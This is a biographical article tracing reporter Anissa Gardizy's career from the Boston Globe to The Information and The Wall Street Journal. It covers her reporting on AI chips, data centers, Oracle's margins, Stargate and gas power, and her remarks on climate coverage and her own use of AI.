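# Anissa Gardizy: her career and path to covering AI infrastructure

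## Who Anissa Gardizy is, and how she became a business reporter

Anissa Gardizy is an American business reporter who covers AI infrastructure, meaning the chips, data centers, networking and energy supply that AI depends on. She started working at The Information, a subscription technology news site, in March 2023. The Wall Street Journal reportedly hired her in June 2026 to cover the same subject, starting 6 July.

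AI companies train and run most of their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that come mostly from Nvidia. The chips sit in data centers, which are buildings full of servers with the power supply and cooling they need. The largest AI projects use so much electricity that their developers state the capacity in gigawatts, or billions of watts. Many companies that need this equipment rent it, either from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage over the internet, or from a neocloud, a newer and smaller provider that deals mainly in AI chips. This gives a business reporter a lot to follow, including who pays for the buildings, who gets the chips, and who makes money on the rent. Chris Roush (2023) published the staff memo on Gardizy's hiring in *The Information hires Gardizy to cover cloud providers*, on Talking Biz News, a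 website about business journalism. In the memo, Amir Efrati of The Information called AWS "one of the biggest cash machines ever created" and complained that outsiders could see too little of it.

### Training and internships

Gardizy trained in journalism and also studied some economics. She was in the class of 2018 at North Penn High School in Pennsylvania. According to an *Alumni Spotlight* profile in the school's newspaper, The Knight Crier, she wrote for the paper for two years and was its editor in chief as a senior. She also directed and anchored the program "Mornings" on the school's television station.

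She then studied journalism at Emerson College in Boston, where in her first year she wrote for the student newspaper, the Berkeley Beacon, and worked for one of the college's television stations. Emerson "only offers degrees in the communications and the arts," she told her former school's paper, which may be why she took her economics classes at Framingham State University, west of Boston.

It is less clear when she finished at Emerson. In *Boston Globe hires Gardizy as digital producer for business*, Roush (2021) wrote that February that she "is finished her journalism degree," which could mean she already had it. But seven months later, Concordia's *Anissa Gardizy* (2021), a biography on the site of a nonprofit that runs policy conferences, current as of 19 September 2021, described her as still "finishing" the degree while taking the Framingham State classes. The preceding sentence is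 nearly the same in both texts (she began at the Globe "as the business co-op when she was a sophomore in college"), so both probably draw on one original, and "finished" looks like a slip for "finishing." A later Talking Biz News notice about a 2022 job change and WGBH's *Anissa Gardizy*, an undated biography at Boston's public broadcaster, both describe the degree in the past tense. None of the four sources gives a graduation year. 2022 would fit a four-year degree started in 2018, but that is only an inference from the usual length of a degree.

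While still a student, she interned at two newsrooms besides the Globe. She worked at The Information in the summer of 2020 and at the Telegram & Gazette, the daily paper in Worcester, Massachusetts, sometime before February 2021 (the notices give no exact date). Her WGBH biography also lists a byline in STAT, a health and medicine news site.

The only account of what Gardizy wrote at The Information that summer is Efrati's memo, which Roush published and which describes each story in no more than a phrase. The first was about the rapid expansion of Gopuff, a company that delivers snacks, drinks and household goods from its own small warehouses. Another was about nervous advertisers on TikTok. Efrati did not explain why they were nervous, but in August 2020 President Donald Trump signed orders that threatened the app's business in the United States, which gave advertisers there reason to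 worry. Gardizy shared the byline on the third story, about an unnamed alternative-housing startup that was faltering, with a colleague whom Efrati called only "Cory."

### Jobs at The Boston Globe

Gardizy joined the Globe's business desk in January 2020, in her second year at Emerson. She was the desk's co-op, a student on a paid work placement that lasts several months.

In February 2021 the paper made her digital producer for business news. According to Roush, she worked on the section's digital strategy and oversaw its web page. She also reported, and was particularly interested in breaking news, the biotech industry, and "the intersection between technology and cities." By that September, her Concordia biography listed "last-mile delivery" among her interests. This is the final leg of a package's or meal's trip to the customer, and several of her stories covered it.

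By September 2021, Gardizy was part of the Globe's technology team, though she would not have "technology" in her title for another year. That month Gregory Huang, the Globe's business editor, announced a larger technology section, and *Boston Globe expanding tech coverage* (Roush, 2021) quotes his announcement at length. Huang had just hired Aaron Pressman from Fortune and Pranshu Verma from The New York Times. He described them as additions to an existing team of Hiawatha Bray, Scott Kirsner and Gardizy. He promised daily coverage, "with a critical eye," of everything from new startups to hiring and firing at the region's biggest employers. Gardizy was then still the section's digital producer, or at least still working on its digital strategy.

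In between, she was a general assignment business reporter, which means she took stories as they came instead of keeping to a beat, a subject that a reporter covers continuously. No notice gives a start date for that job. She had evidently handed over the digital work by August 2022, because Roush (2022), in *Kohli becomes GA biz reporter for Boston Globe*, reported that a colleague, Diti Kohli, had been "managing all things digital" for the business section.

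The same notice, published on 26 August 2022, helps to date Gardizy's last move at the paper, to technology and innovation reporter. It announced that Kohli was becoming a general assignment business reporter, the job Gardizy was leaving or had just left. Agility PR's *North America (Archive September 5)* (2022), a list of journalists' job changes dated 4 September, reports that Gardizy "is now Technology and Innovation Reporter." She therefore changed jobs in late August or the first days of September, though neither item gives the exact day.

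Her WGBH biography describes the new beat as emerging industries and trends, culture, and breaking news about startups and publicly traded technology firms. The Globe had described the beat in a job advertisement, *Business Reporter, Technology & Innovation*, posted on 1 March 2022. The editors wanted someone who understood the industry and could also portray the region's "special relationship with innovation," from the early computer companies along Route 128 to the birth of venture capital. It is unknown whether Gardizy filled that vacancy.

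### The Globe stories

In his memo, Efrati singled out four of her Globe stories. At least two, on Bose and CloudKitchens, are from the spring of 2022, before she had the technology title.

Bose makes headphones and speakers in Framingham, Massachusetts. Efrati found it interesting that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owned the company, though MIT's stake is a majority of the shares, without voting rights, given by the founder, Amar Bose. A local site, Framingham Source, had already reported part of the story in *Bose Lays Off a Couple Hundred Employees* (2022), published on 30 March. More than 15 people confirmed to the site that they had lost their jobs in what employees called "rolling layoffs." None would speak on the record, for fear of hurting their severance packages, and Bose's spokesperson, Joanne Berthiaume, did not answer the site's emails.

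The Globe's more detailed story followed in early May, and two other outlets summarized it. According to Engadget's *Bose is reportedly laying off staff amid poor sales*, the Globe relied on recently departed employees and on public data, which showed Bose's headcount falling from 9,000 in 2019 to 7,000 in 2021. The former employees said that Bose had missed its sales targets as new products struggled, including its SoundControl hearing aids and Frames audio glasses. The latest layoffs, in March, had cut 245 jobs and eliminated the health division, which made the hearing aids. Bose's chief executive, Lila Snyder, reportedly closed the division after an outside review concluded that Bose should drop that work. This time Berthiaume responded, confirming the March layoffs and saying they would let Bose concentrate on the products that "matter most" to customers. She declined to discuss staff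 numbers or strategy.

The audiologist Abram Bailey relayed more of the Globe's findings in HearingTracker's *Bose Soundcontrol Hearing Aids* (2022). Bose's sales had dropped by almost $1 billion between 2019 and 2021, and one former employee told the Globe, "To say morale is low is an understatement." Bose sent Bailey a statement on 5 May that did not address the end of the division but said that the hearing aids were still on sale and that the company remained committed to technology that helps people hear. Engadget and HearingTracker both credited the Globe without naming a reporter, so the evidence that Gardizy broke the story is Efrati's memo.

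The next two stories were about food delivery. Gardizy broke the news, Efrati wrote, that Travis Kalanick, a co-founder and former chief executive of Uber, was bringing his next company, CloudKitchens, to Boston. CloudKitchens buys old warehouses and divides them into "ghost kitchens," which have no dining room and where restaurants cook for delivery apps. WGBH's *Corby Kummer* (2022), a local radio discussion from 26 April, describes a warehouse on Shirley Street in the Roxbury neighborhood with more than two dozen kitchens for rent to local restaurants and national chains. The company told restaurant owners that their profits would soar. Kummer, a food writer, thought the kitchens were "very bad deals for restaurants," because turnover was high and the company offered small businesses no help when orders fell short.

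Efrati summed up the Chick-fil-A story as "clogged streets caused by Chick-fil-A food delivery orders." The fast-food chain had stayed out of Boston for almost a decade after a former mayor, Thomas Menino, denounced its president at the time, Dan Cathy, for opposing same-sex marriage. It opened on Boylston Street in 2022, and The Boston Globe's *Here’s a chain that won’t be on the new Mass. Pike menu* (2025) says it became "a magnet for food-delivery mopeds." Cars were a problem too. A photograph from the evening of 9 March 2023 in Streetsblog Mass' *Mayor Wu Introduces Ordinance to Regulate Delivery App Companies* (2025) shows four cars outside the restaurant, three of them double-parked, with a delivery driver stepping out of one and another car trying to squeeze through to the curb. The city later installed protected bike lanes and changed the parking rules on that block. In February 2025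 Mayor Michelle Wu proposed an ordinance to regulate the delivery companies. The problem Gardizy covered had lasted, but there is no sign that her article led to any of these measures.

Her two delivery subjects overlapped in September 2025, when Chick-fil-A (2025) announced a delivery-only kitchen inside Boston's CloudKitchens, under the same operator as its Copley Square restaurant.

Gardizy's stories about Gopuff, CloudKitchens and traffic on Boylston Street all dealt with the physical side of businesses that customers see only as apps, such as finding a warehouse or a place to park. Data centers are a much larger example, so the stories seem to have been some preparation for her later work, though she could hardly have planned it.

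The fourth story, The Boston Globe's *Caroline Ellison, math whiz and Newton native, was bound for success* (2022), came out on 7 December. It profiled Ellison, who had run Alameda Research, the trading firm founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. Alameda and FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, amid reports that FTX had lent customers' money to Alameda. The story was of local interest because Ellison, the daughter of two MIT economists, grew up in Newton, just outside Boston.

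Ellison did not respond to interview requests and her parents would not comment, so the profile draws on conversations and online exchanges with more than a dozen people who had known her, as well as her Tumblr blog and old podcast interviews. The best-known reporting comes from the Newton North High School class of 2012's 10-year reunion, held the night before Thanksgiving at a Sons of Italy hall in Waltham. Ellison did not attend, but over pizza and tequila shots her former classmates told "a Globe reporter at the event" that she had had a small circle of friends and a reputation for taking high-level courses. One of them, Lena Golick, was not surprised that Ellison had become a chief executive so young, but could not reconcile the scandal with the person she knew, saying, "She never cheated, that was definitely not her." Another classmate, Adriana O'Connor, recalled in a phone interview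 that Ellison would leave English class early and tell everyone she was going to a math class at MIT.

In his memo, Efrati identifies Gardizy as the reporter at the reunion and writes that she "infiltrated" it, possibly as a joke. The profile does not explain how she got in or whether she introduced herself as a reporter at the door. She was not an alumna, having left a high school in another state only four years earlier.

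The profile mostly repeats what CoinDesk and The Wall Street Journal had already reported about the collapse, but it adds an account of Ellison's rise. She was captain of her school math team, studied mathematics at Stanford, and took a trading job at Jane Street in New York, where she met Bankman-Fried. She joined Alameda in 2018 and shared the top job by August 2021. Some of the most damaging material came from her own blog. Months before that promotion, she wrote that she did not "have that much responsibility" at work, and in 2022 she wrote of the crypto industry that "it's mostly scams and memes when you get down to it."

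The method was much the same as with Bose. The people most directly involved were saying little or nothing, so the reporting relied on former employees in one case and former classmates in the other. That habit is useful for anyone about to cover a company as closed as AWS.

When the profile appeared, investigators were still working out what had happened at the two firms. Ellison pleaded guilty later that month to conspiracy to commit fraud and money laundering (Fortune, 2023), and a judge sentenced her to two years in prison in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024). By then, Gardizy had been at The Information for a year and a half.

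## From cloud providers to AI infrastructure: The Information, 2023 to 2026

In a memo of 15 February 2023, which Roush published, Amir Efrati assigned Gardizy to cover AWS and other cloud providers from San Francisco, starting on 13 March. The beat was narrower than her current one. Efrati gave AWS's profits and secrecy as one reason for it. He also noted that rented servers ran businesses "from streaming to commerce" and AI products such as ChatGPT, which had been public for less than three months. His other reasons included the political fight over TikTok and Microsoft's cybersecurity failures.

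The Information sells subscriptions to its mostly paywalled articles. Judging by the menus on its website, it also sells advertising, runs events, and offers a "Pro" version with databases of AI chips and data centers. A site that charges its readers needs news they can't get free elsewhere, which helps explain why so many of Gardizy's stories are labeled "exclusive." Some of its sponsors are companies on her beat, such as Nebius, a neocloud that was the "featured partner" on her newsletter's page in March 2026.

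The Information hired Gardizy as a cloud reporter, and her beat gradually widened until, by late 2025, she was covering all of AI infrastructure. A cloud reporter follows what providers charge, who their customers are, and which providers are gaining on the others. An AI infrastructure reporter also covers the lenders, developers and energy companies behind the data centers, and the AI companies that use them.

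### The chip shortage

Her first stories kept close to the subjects described in the memo. Her staff page at The Information lists one about customers' doubts over AWS's AI strategy and another reporting that TikTok's cloud provider was less sure than TikTok that the app's plan to survive in the United States was going ahead. She and her colleague Aaron Holmes also reported that Microsoft and Oracle had discussed sharing AI servers because of a shortage.

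That shortage soon became the focus of her reporting. In late July 2023 Gardizy still introduced herself to readers as the site's "cloud computing reporter," but she was writing about Nvidia's competition with the cloud providers that bought its chips. Around the start of August, she reported that Nvidia was asking small cloud providers for the names of their customers. According to Sumability's summary, *In an Unusual Move, Nvidia Wants to Know Its Customers’ Customers* (2023), Nvidia was already giving these providers its newest chips, although they competed with AWS and Google. Knowing the customers' names could let it favor certain AI startups as well. Some of the providers feared losing access to the latest chips if they refused, according to This Week in Startups' *Uber earnings, Nvidia asks for its cloud provider's customers, Google overhauls Assistant*. Because chips were so scarce,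 Nvidia had power over who could rent them, which a reporter covering only the cloud providers would have missed.

In October 2023 Gardizy reported that Crusoe Energy, a former cryptocurrency miner that had begun renting servers to AI developers, had borrowed $200 million from the investment firm Upper90. The loan was mainly for buying Nvidia's H100, the most advanced AI chip then on sale, and the chips served as collateral. The Verge's *Using Nvidia GPUs as collateral is spreading* (2023) repeated her report on 23 October, so her story dates from that day or shortly before.

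In a newsletter for The Information, she put the price of an H100 at $32,000. At that price, $200 million would buy at most 6,250, less than a third of the roughly 20,000 that Crusoe planned to offer. Crusoe had three and a half years to repay the loan but expected revenue from the chips for seven, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication that summarized her reporting. Upper90 could therefore get its money back even if the chips became obsolete halfway through those seven years. Crusoe would be in more trouble, and the article described its fate as "intertwined with Nvidia's." Upper90 was evidently satisfied with the arrangement, since it made Crusoe another loan, of $225 million, which ABF Journal reported in March 2025.

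### xAI stops renting and starts building

Gardizy's coverage of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, best shows why the cloud beat had to grow. Citing one person involved in the talks, she reported earlier in 2024 that xAI was negotiating to rent $10 billion worth of servers from Oracle over several years. The deal would have made xAI one of Oracle's largest customers. The report was an ordinary cloud story about a provider and a customer.

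In July she reported that the talks between xAI and Oracle had ended, this time citing several people involved, as Bajwa noted in a summary for Reuters. Musk wanted a supercomputer sooner than Oracle thought possible, and Oracle doubted that xAI's preferred site had enough power. Musk then confirmed the main point on X. He wrote that xAI would build the system itself because its competitiveness "depends on being faster than any other AI company," according to Mobile World Live. He also said that xAI had trained its Grok 2 model on 24,000 chips from Oracle. Data Center Dynamics put xAI's existing rental at around 16,000, and neither outlet explained the difference.

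xAI's machine, Colossus, was running by early September 2024, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*. It had 100,000 H100s in a former home-appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Gardizy's long feature about it in November opens with a small propeller plane circling the building while its passengers take photographs. They worked for a competing data center company and wanted to know how xAI powered and cooled the place. For this scene The Information relied on a person with direct knowledge of the flight and on photographs that it had viewed. The passengers noticed the many gas turbines that Musk had trucked in.

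The feature describes "anxiety and confusion" among leaders at rivals such as OpenAI. But Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor and so not neutral, told The Information's AI newsletter that a cluster of this size was "table stakes" for what xAI wanted to do. The newsletter also reported that it was unclear whether Musk had finished the cluster in four months, as he said.

xAI had been a cloud customer, and for a cloud reporter the story could have ended when it stopped negotiating with Oracle. Instead Gardizy followed it to Memphis, where the subject was now construction speed, turbines and cooling. Her other stories from that November, which her staff page at The Information lists, covered a possible $100 billion data center for OpenAI, customers' worries about Nvidia's new servers, and what Donald Trump's choice for interior secretary might mean for data centers' energy projects. None of them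 is mainly about a cloud provider.

xAI had gone from renting computing capacity to building its own. In 2026, according to a techyes news digest that cites Bloomberg, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, rented out the original Colossus after running into technical trouble there.

### The Oracle documents

Oracle found other tenants. In September 2025 its executives predicted $381 billion in revenue over five fiscal years from renting specialized servers to OpenAI and other AI developers, and its shares soared. On 7 October Gardizy, Anita Ramaswamy and Cory Weinberg (who may be the "Cory" of her internship story) reported in The Information that internal documents showed "razor-thin" gross margins on this business. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, which here include chips and data centers.

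In the quarter that ended in August 2025, Oracle took in about $900 million from renting out servers with Nvidia chips and made a gross profit of about $125 million. Chang and Chen of DIGITIMES Asia, who relayed these figures, put the margin at 14%. Over about a year, the margin averaged 16% and ranged from less than 10% to slightly more than 20%, while sales nearly tripled, according to Sun (2025). Oracle as a whole, which still sold a lot of software, had a margin of around 70%.

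Oracle had lost nearly $100 million in the quarter on rentals of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, but part of the loss was probably temporary. The article attributed it partly to timing, because Oracle has to pay for a data center before its customers start paying rent. Kawa quoted the Blackwell figure from the article's last paragraph in *Oracle tumbles after report that it’s lost nearly $100 million*. Oracle's shares fell by more than 7% during the day after the article came out, before partly recovering, and the company declined to comment, according to Techzine's *Cloud costs put pressure on Oracle shares*.

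Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells Oracle the chips, responded that Oracle's AI cloud would be "wonderfully profitable." The Information made the remark the headline of a short follow-up. Huang was talking about the future, and the documents covered the past year, so his answer does not contradict the story.

Oracle responded the following week, when Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, told financial analysts that the AI data center business would eventually reach a gross margin of 30% to 40%. Gardizy covered this for The Information and compared it with the 16% in the documents. On the August quarter's revenue, Magouyrk's range would have meant a gross profit of $270 million to $360 million instead of $125 million, but the margin would still have been only about half of Oracle's usual one. Magouyrk gave a target and did not dispute the historical figures.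 Gardizy's headline added that Oracle was struggling to profit from older Nvidia chips. That is harder to attribute to timing, since those chips had been available to rent for longer. It also raises the same question as the Crusoe loan, which is how many years a chip can stay profitable.

### The newsletter and Stargate

By then Gardizy could cover such questions in The Information's AI Infrastructure newsletter, which first appeared on 29 September 2025. She and Efrati wrote the first edition, on whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could get the 250 gigawatts of power he wanted. The newsletter's stated subject was "the data centers, chips, networking and energy that power AI." At first it had no fixed schedule. An early version of its page calls it "occasional," and only two more editions followed by the end of November.

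On 15 December The Information relaunched it with a second writer, Ann Davis Vaughan, who had covered energy and technology for two decades as a journalist and investment analyst. It soon came out every Monday, and the two took turns writing it. Between January and March 2026 Vaughan wrote about gas pipelines, power lines and a comedian campaigning against data centers in Wisconsin. Gardizy wrote more about companies and deals, including new neoclouds and Anthropic's discussions about securing at least 10 gigawatts of capacity.

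Two of her editions that winter covered Stargate, the $500 billion data center initiative that OpenAI and its partners had announced at the White House in January 2025. On 23 February 2026 she wrote that Stargate had no staff. People in the industry, and even inside OpenAI, had been joking for a year that it was less a master plan than a "vibe." The edition built on an article she had published over the weekend, and The Information reported that Oracle's shares dipped after the news. The joint venture had stalled, but OpenAI was still building with partners under the Stargate name, most visibly in Abilene, Texas.

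On 9 March, Gardizy wrote about the data center in Abilene. Bloomberg had reported the previous Friday that Oracle and OpenAI would not expand it. Gardizy added that OpenAI, Oracle's customer, had turned down the extra space several weeks earlier, which matters to anyone judging Oracle.

*OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a later account by Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects, also reports that OpenAI dropped the expansion in March. It adds that Microsoft later took the capacity, so the site did not lack demand. The developer was Crusoe, which had pledged its chips to Upper90 in 2023. Crusoe had finished the first two buildings in a year, faster than any others Cleanview had measured. But the site went offline for days at a time during its first winter, and the third and fourth buildings, due in March 2026, were not running in June.

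### The forecast of delays

Gardizy had already written in November 2025 that builders had been telling her for months that many of the gigawatt-size projects were behind schedule. In *Why Data Centers Are Falling Behind Schedule; Jensen Huang’s Power Summit*, published on 22 December, she reported that executives and investors expected delays to be one of the defining themes of 2026 and to separate the best operators from the rest.

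The first part held up well. In April 2026 the data firm SynMax compared satellite images with public schedules and saw clear progress on one of six planned buildings at a 1.4-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. It estimated that the first building would be ready in December 2027 at the earliest, according to index.vn's report on the findings. The developer had projected completion in the second half of 2026. In June, Blunt (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *America’s Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule* that the gap between plans and construction had widened in recent months, and blamed supply backlogs, permit fights and a lack of power. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that in some towns the mere rumor of a data center was enough to start organized opposition.

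OpenAI disagreed, telling the Financial Times that its build-out was "on schedule," in a statement quoted by longform.social. It was responding to the satellite data, not to Gardizy's stories. Oracle has also continued work on Project Jupiter, a site in New Mexico for OpenAI. State officials blocked a gas pipeline for the site in March, but October notices on Oracle's *AI Data Centers* page describe a revised energy plan and more than $994 million in contracts for local firms.

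A better objection is that the delays may look worse than they are. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts, argued that claims that half the year's projects were running late came from models built by taking press releases at face value. If a project was never realistic, its missed date is little evidence of slow construction. A lot was also getting built, and Data Center World cites JLL, a property firm, as finding that North American customers took up a record 25 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier.

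An industry can grow at a record pace and still miss its dates. Gardizy's sources had predicted that delays would be a theme of 2026, without giving a percentage, and they clearly were. There is less evidence on whether delays separated good operators from bad ones, but one comparison is consistent with this. Cleanview reported that a site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when it had five times as much capacity as Stargate.

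### The move to The Wall Street Journal

In her last months at The Information, Gardizy also wrote about how AI companies would pay for their infrastructure. On 5 April 2026, she and Efrati reported that Altman had committed OpenAI to spending $600 billion over five years and privately wanted to take the company public as early as the fourth quarter. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had voiced concerns. Gardizy's other stories that spring covered Blackstone's purchases of data center companies and a 3.5-gigawatt chip deal for Anthropic, according to her staff page, which by then was headed "Cloud. Data Centers. Chips. Energy."

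On 11 June, Roush (2026) announced in *WSJ hires The Information's Gardizy* that the Journal had hired her to cover "cloud computing and artificial intelligence infrastructure," which includes both her original beat and her later one. The notice omits data centers and energy because its description of her work at The Information closely follows Efrati's memo, which was more than three years old by then. It gave her start date as 6 July.

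## What she has said about AI's energy use and about reporting

On 8 April 2026, two months before news of her move to the Journal, Gardizy moderated a panel at Boston College called "The Business of Climate." It was the last of four events on journalism and climate change. According to Boston College's *‘Climate Is Every Story’* (2026), two teachers in the college's journalism program, Scott Helman and Janelle Nanos, came up with the idea for the series. Helman had spent years at The Boston Globe, and Nanos was an assistant business editor there. Their Globe ties may explain how Gardizy, a San Francisco reporter who covers data centers, came to moderate the panel.

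Gardizy moderated the panel, and moderators mostly ask questions. *Sustainable profit*, a report on the panel by a student, Tebbetts, quotes only one remark of hers, about "major changes" in the incentives for companies to help the climate. She said much more afterward in an interview with another student, Christian Uva, who published it as *The impact of AI*. Nearly everything on record about her opinions comes from that short interview.

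She has also appeared on TITV, The Information's weekday video show. On 23 February 2026 she discussed Stargate's troubles, and The Information introduced her as its "Cloud Reporter," although her beat was much wider by then. On 9 March she discussed topics including the Abilene site and what The Information called Nvidia's "$150 million move to take over the site." On 10 June, the day before Roush reported her new job, she talked about OpenAI, according to The Information's *Mythos-class Model Claude Fable 5 Early Reviews* (2026). The show's episode descriptions give her topics but do not quote her.

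HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco, listed her as a speaker for its meeting of 6 to 9 April. She was in Boston for part of that time and could have spoken on another day, but the listing alone is not proof that she did. She does not appear to have commented publicly on AI safety, alignment or catastrophic risk.

### Why she covers technology

When Uva asked what had driven her to report on generative AI companies, Gardizy said, "I knew that I had to figure out how to specialize myself." She had thought about which subject would matter later in her career, and chose technology companies because they "kind of shape all aspects of our life." She also expected to have an interesting perspective on them because she had grown up with their products.

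Growing up with apps helps somewhat in covering Gopuff or TikTok, but it doesn't explain as well why Gardizy covers data centers. She came to specialize in them largely because Efrati assigned her to cloud providers in 2023 and a chip shortage followed.

### Electricity prices, gas and climate goals

Gardizy told Uva that data center companies know they have a bad reputation and that many take steps to be environmentally friendly, such as installing closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same liquid instead of letting water evaporate. Uva had also asked about carbon footprints, but closed-loop cooling mainly saves water. Gardizy said that when big technology companies discuss energy, they now mean consumers' electricity prices, not the environment. She said they talk less about decarbonization and that, under the Trump administration, "everyone's talking about" new gas plants.

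She called this "shocking," at least to a reporter. Three years earlier, she said, big technology companies would not have been talking about buying gas turbines, and she added, "It doesn't make sense to me."

In March 2025, Gardizy reported in The Information that Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, had secured 4.5 gigawatts of gas power, which a partner's turbines were to supply by 2027. Crusoe was seeking tenants, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, for the data centers the turbines would power. Data Center Dynamics noted that Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, would not tell her whether any of the power was for Stargate.

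The turbines came from a venture that Fortune (2025) had covered that January. Chevron, the investment firm Engine No. 1 and the manufacturer GE Vernova planned to put gas plants beside data centers, starting with seven large turbines. In *Crusoe Secures 4.5GW of Natural Gas to Power AI Data Centers*, McKay also reported seven turbines in the Crusoe deal and named Engine No. 1 and Chevron as the buyers.

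At least some of the turbines seem to have gone to Microsoft instead. In June 2026 Chevron announced a 20-year agreement to supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts of gas power from Project Kilby, a plant in Reeves County, Texas. Blum (2026) reports in *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* that the plant will use at least seven large GE Vernova turbines and several smaller ones from Caterpillar. In *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026), an executive at Engine No. 1's power company told Argus Media that the firm had secured about four gigawatts of turbines before it had a customer, and that this was "critical" to winning the deal. Neither article mentions Crusoe, so it is unclear what became of the agreement Gardizy reported.

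Kilby supports her point about gas. Microsoft and Chevron had entered exclusive talks a week before the interview (Fortune, 2026), so she may have had those talks in mind. Anthropic has since turned to gas too. In November, the Financial Times reported that the company had taken over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators from a Texas firm, OnePWR, for $3.4 billion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*).

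Her "three years" also holds up. Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's new-energy business, told Blum that the big technology companies had at first been "very focused on renewable power only." He said the conversation turned to gas about two years before August 2026, when they realized the grid could not carry the loads they needed. Gustavson sells gas and has reason to make the shift to it sound inevitable, but his date fits other evidence. Musk had trucked turbines into Memphis by November 2024. Crusoe ordered the first 10 of its 29 turbines that December, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova Delivers 29 LM2500XPRESS Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Packages to Crusoe*.

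All of this happened before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Demand for power had already pushed companies toward gas, though his administration may have made them more comfortable talking about it. Uva had asked whether anything had changed under the administration, and Gardizy's answer could leave the impression that the administration caused the turn to gas.

The evidence on electricity prices is mixed. Engine No. 1's executive told Argus Media, "We do not want to drive up costs on ratepayers," and the partners had made a similar point in January 2025, when they said their plants would not at first send power through the grid. But these are energy companies, and in the statement that Blum quotes, Microsoft's Noelle Walsh spoke of power that can "scale quickly and reliably" and mentioned neither household bills nor the climate. Walsh's statement supports Gardizy's point that the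 environment has dropped out of the conversation more than it supports her point that prices have replaced it.

Michael Copley, who covers climate for National Public Radio, said on the panel Gardizy moderated that companies had gone quieter about the climate in public. "But the investments are still being made, and the concerns are still there," he said. Blum writes that Microsoft has relaxed its climate goals without abandoning them, and Kilby has room for solar power and batteries later.

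Companies also still buy a lot of clean power. The Irving Institute's *Energy Experts Tackle AI’s Voracious Appetite for Electricity* (2026) credits Adrian Anderson, the head of energy at the data center company Equinix, with buying more than 55 gigawatts of carbon-free electricity, about 20 times Kilby's capacity. The comparison makes clean power look somewhat larger than it is, because the total may include Anderson's purchases for earlier employers, and any wind and solar farms in it would run at full output only part of the time.

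So Gardizy was right about the talk and about gas. She went further when she said that companies consider AI so important "that it doesn't matter how much energy they're using." This is her interpretation of their motives, and their purchases of clean power are evidence against its strongest form.

She also told Uva that people in San Francisco think gas, rather than solar panels, might be the fastest way to keep building. Copley had just told the panel the opposite, saying of solar and batteries, "If you want power now, that is your option." He has a good case for anyone starting today, since Argus Media reports that the wait for a gas turbine can reach seven or eight years. Gas is quick mainly for companies that ordered early or can pay to take over someone else's order, as Anthropic did.

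Gardizy did not think many people were following the shift. She said people outside the AI sector simply tell her that AI is bad for the environment. Polls support the second remark. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Pew survey from that summer in which 54% of US adults called data centers mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. It also cites a Gallup poll from March, a month before the interview, in which 71% opposed having AI data centers built in their area. Neither result shows whether people know about the gas turbines, since someone can oppose a data center without knowing what powers it.

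### Climate as part of a business story

Gardizy argued that climate can improve a story in the same way that economics can. She had wanted to report on business because she thought that "numbers and basic economics" would improve her stories, and her economics classes at Framingham State fit that plan. She said reporters should include climate "not because they want to or have a personal reason to" but because it makes the work better. A big story on AI data centers that leaves climate out is "maybe" not as good as it could be, she said. Her argument was more modest than the organizers' claim that "Climate is every beat; every beat is climate," which appeared on Boston College's page for the panel.

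The argument first assumes that more information of this kind makes a story better. That is true only if the information is right, and figures on AI's energy and water use are easy to get wrong or quote without context. In an episode on the backlash against data centers, Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, blamed misleading claims about energy and water for the industry's poor public image. The guest, Brian Janous, has an interest in that explanation because he co-founded the data center infrastructure company Cloverleaf. *A deep-dive on data centers*, an episode of the pro-growth podcast Faster, Please!, also discusses how much of the criticism is warranted. The complaint about misleading claims is fair, but it is a better reason to assign a reporter who can check the numbers than to leave them out.

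Her analogy also depends on climate being as relevant to business as economics is, which is not always true. Every business story involves money, but a paragraph on emissions would have added nothing to the article on Oracle's margins. Gardizy mostly avoids this objection by using big data center stories as her example, since the power supply is a major part of those stories.

Microsoft promised in 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning that it would remove more carbon than it emits. Kilby is due to start in 2028 and its contract lasts 20 years, so Microsoft will be buying gas power long after the deadline. A reporter who asks how the company will meet its target while buying gas power is asking about the climate, but also about business, because the answer depends on the cost of carbon capture and affects whether investors should believe the company's targets.

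Gardizy also claims that a reporter needs no personal reason to include climate. A skeptical reader might answer that deciding which facts improve a story is itself a judgment, and that organizers who call climate the biggest story there is have already made that judgment for their series. This is a serious objection to "every beat is climate," but a weaker one to Gardizy's claim, because her test also allows a reporter to leave climate out when it does not help the story.

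### AI in her own reporting

Gardizy uses AI for research and reporting and told Uva that this seems "very normal" to her. She said that not using it is "a little bit weird" in San Francisco.

One of her two examples was a question for Jensen Huang. She does not usually ask questions in public, and before asking this one she had Claude and ChatGPT reword it so that he would be more likely to answer than to say "no comment." She did not say what the question was or where she asked it. Huang had taken reporters' questions for nearly two hours in San Jose that March, but *Jensen Huang After the Keynote* (2026), Data Center Frontier's report on the session, does not name the people who asked them.

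The trick has a drawback, because a question that a chief executive is happy to answer may be one he finds easy, and "no comment" is sometimes informative. Still, a reporter who gets one question in a crowded room has good reason to want an answer.

She also said that sources often give her only "bits and pieces of information," and that AI is "really good for pulling that all together."

Uva, who described himself as a generative AI skeptic, asked Gardizy how she would persuade him. She said AI can take over other parts of the job and leave more time for talking to people. "AI will never touch original reporting," she said, meaning talking to sources and getting them comfortable with her.

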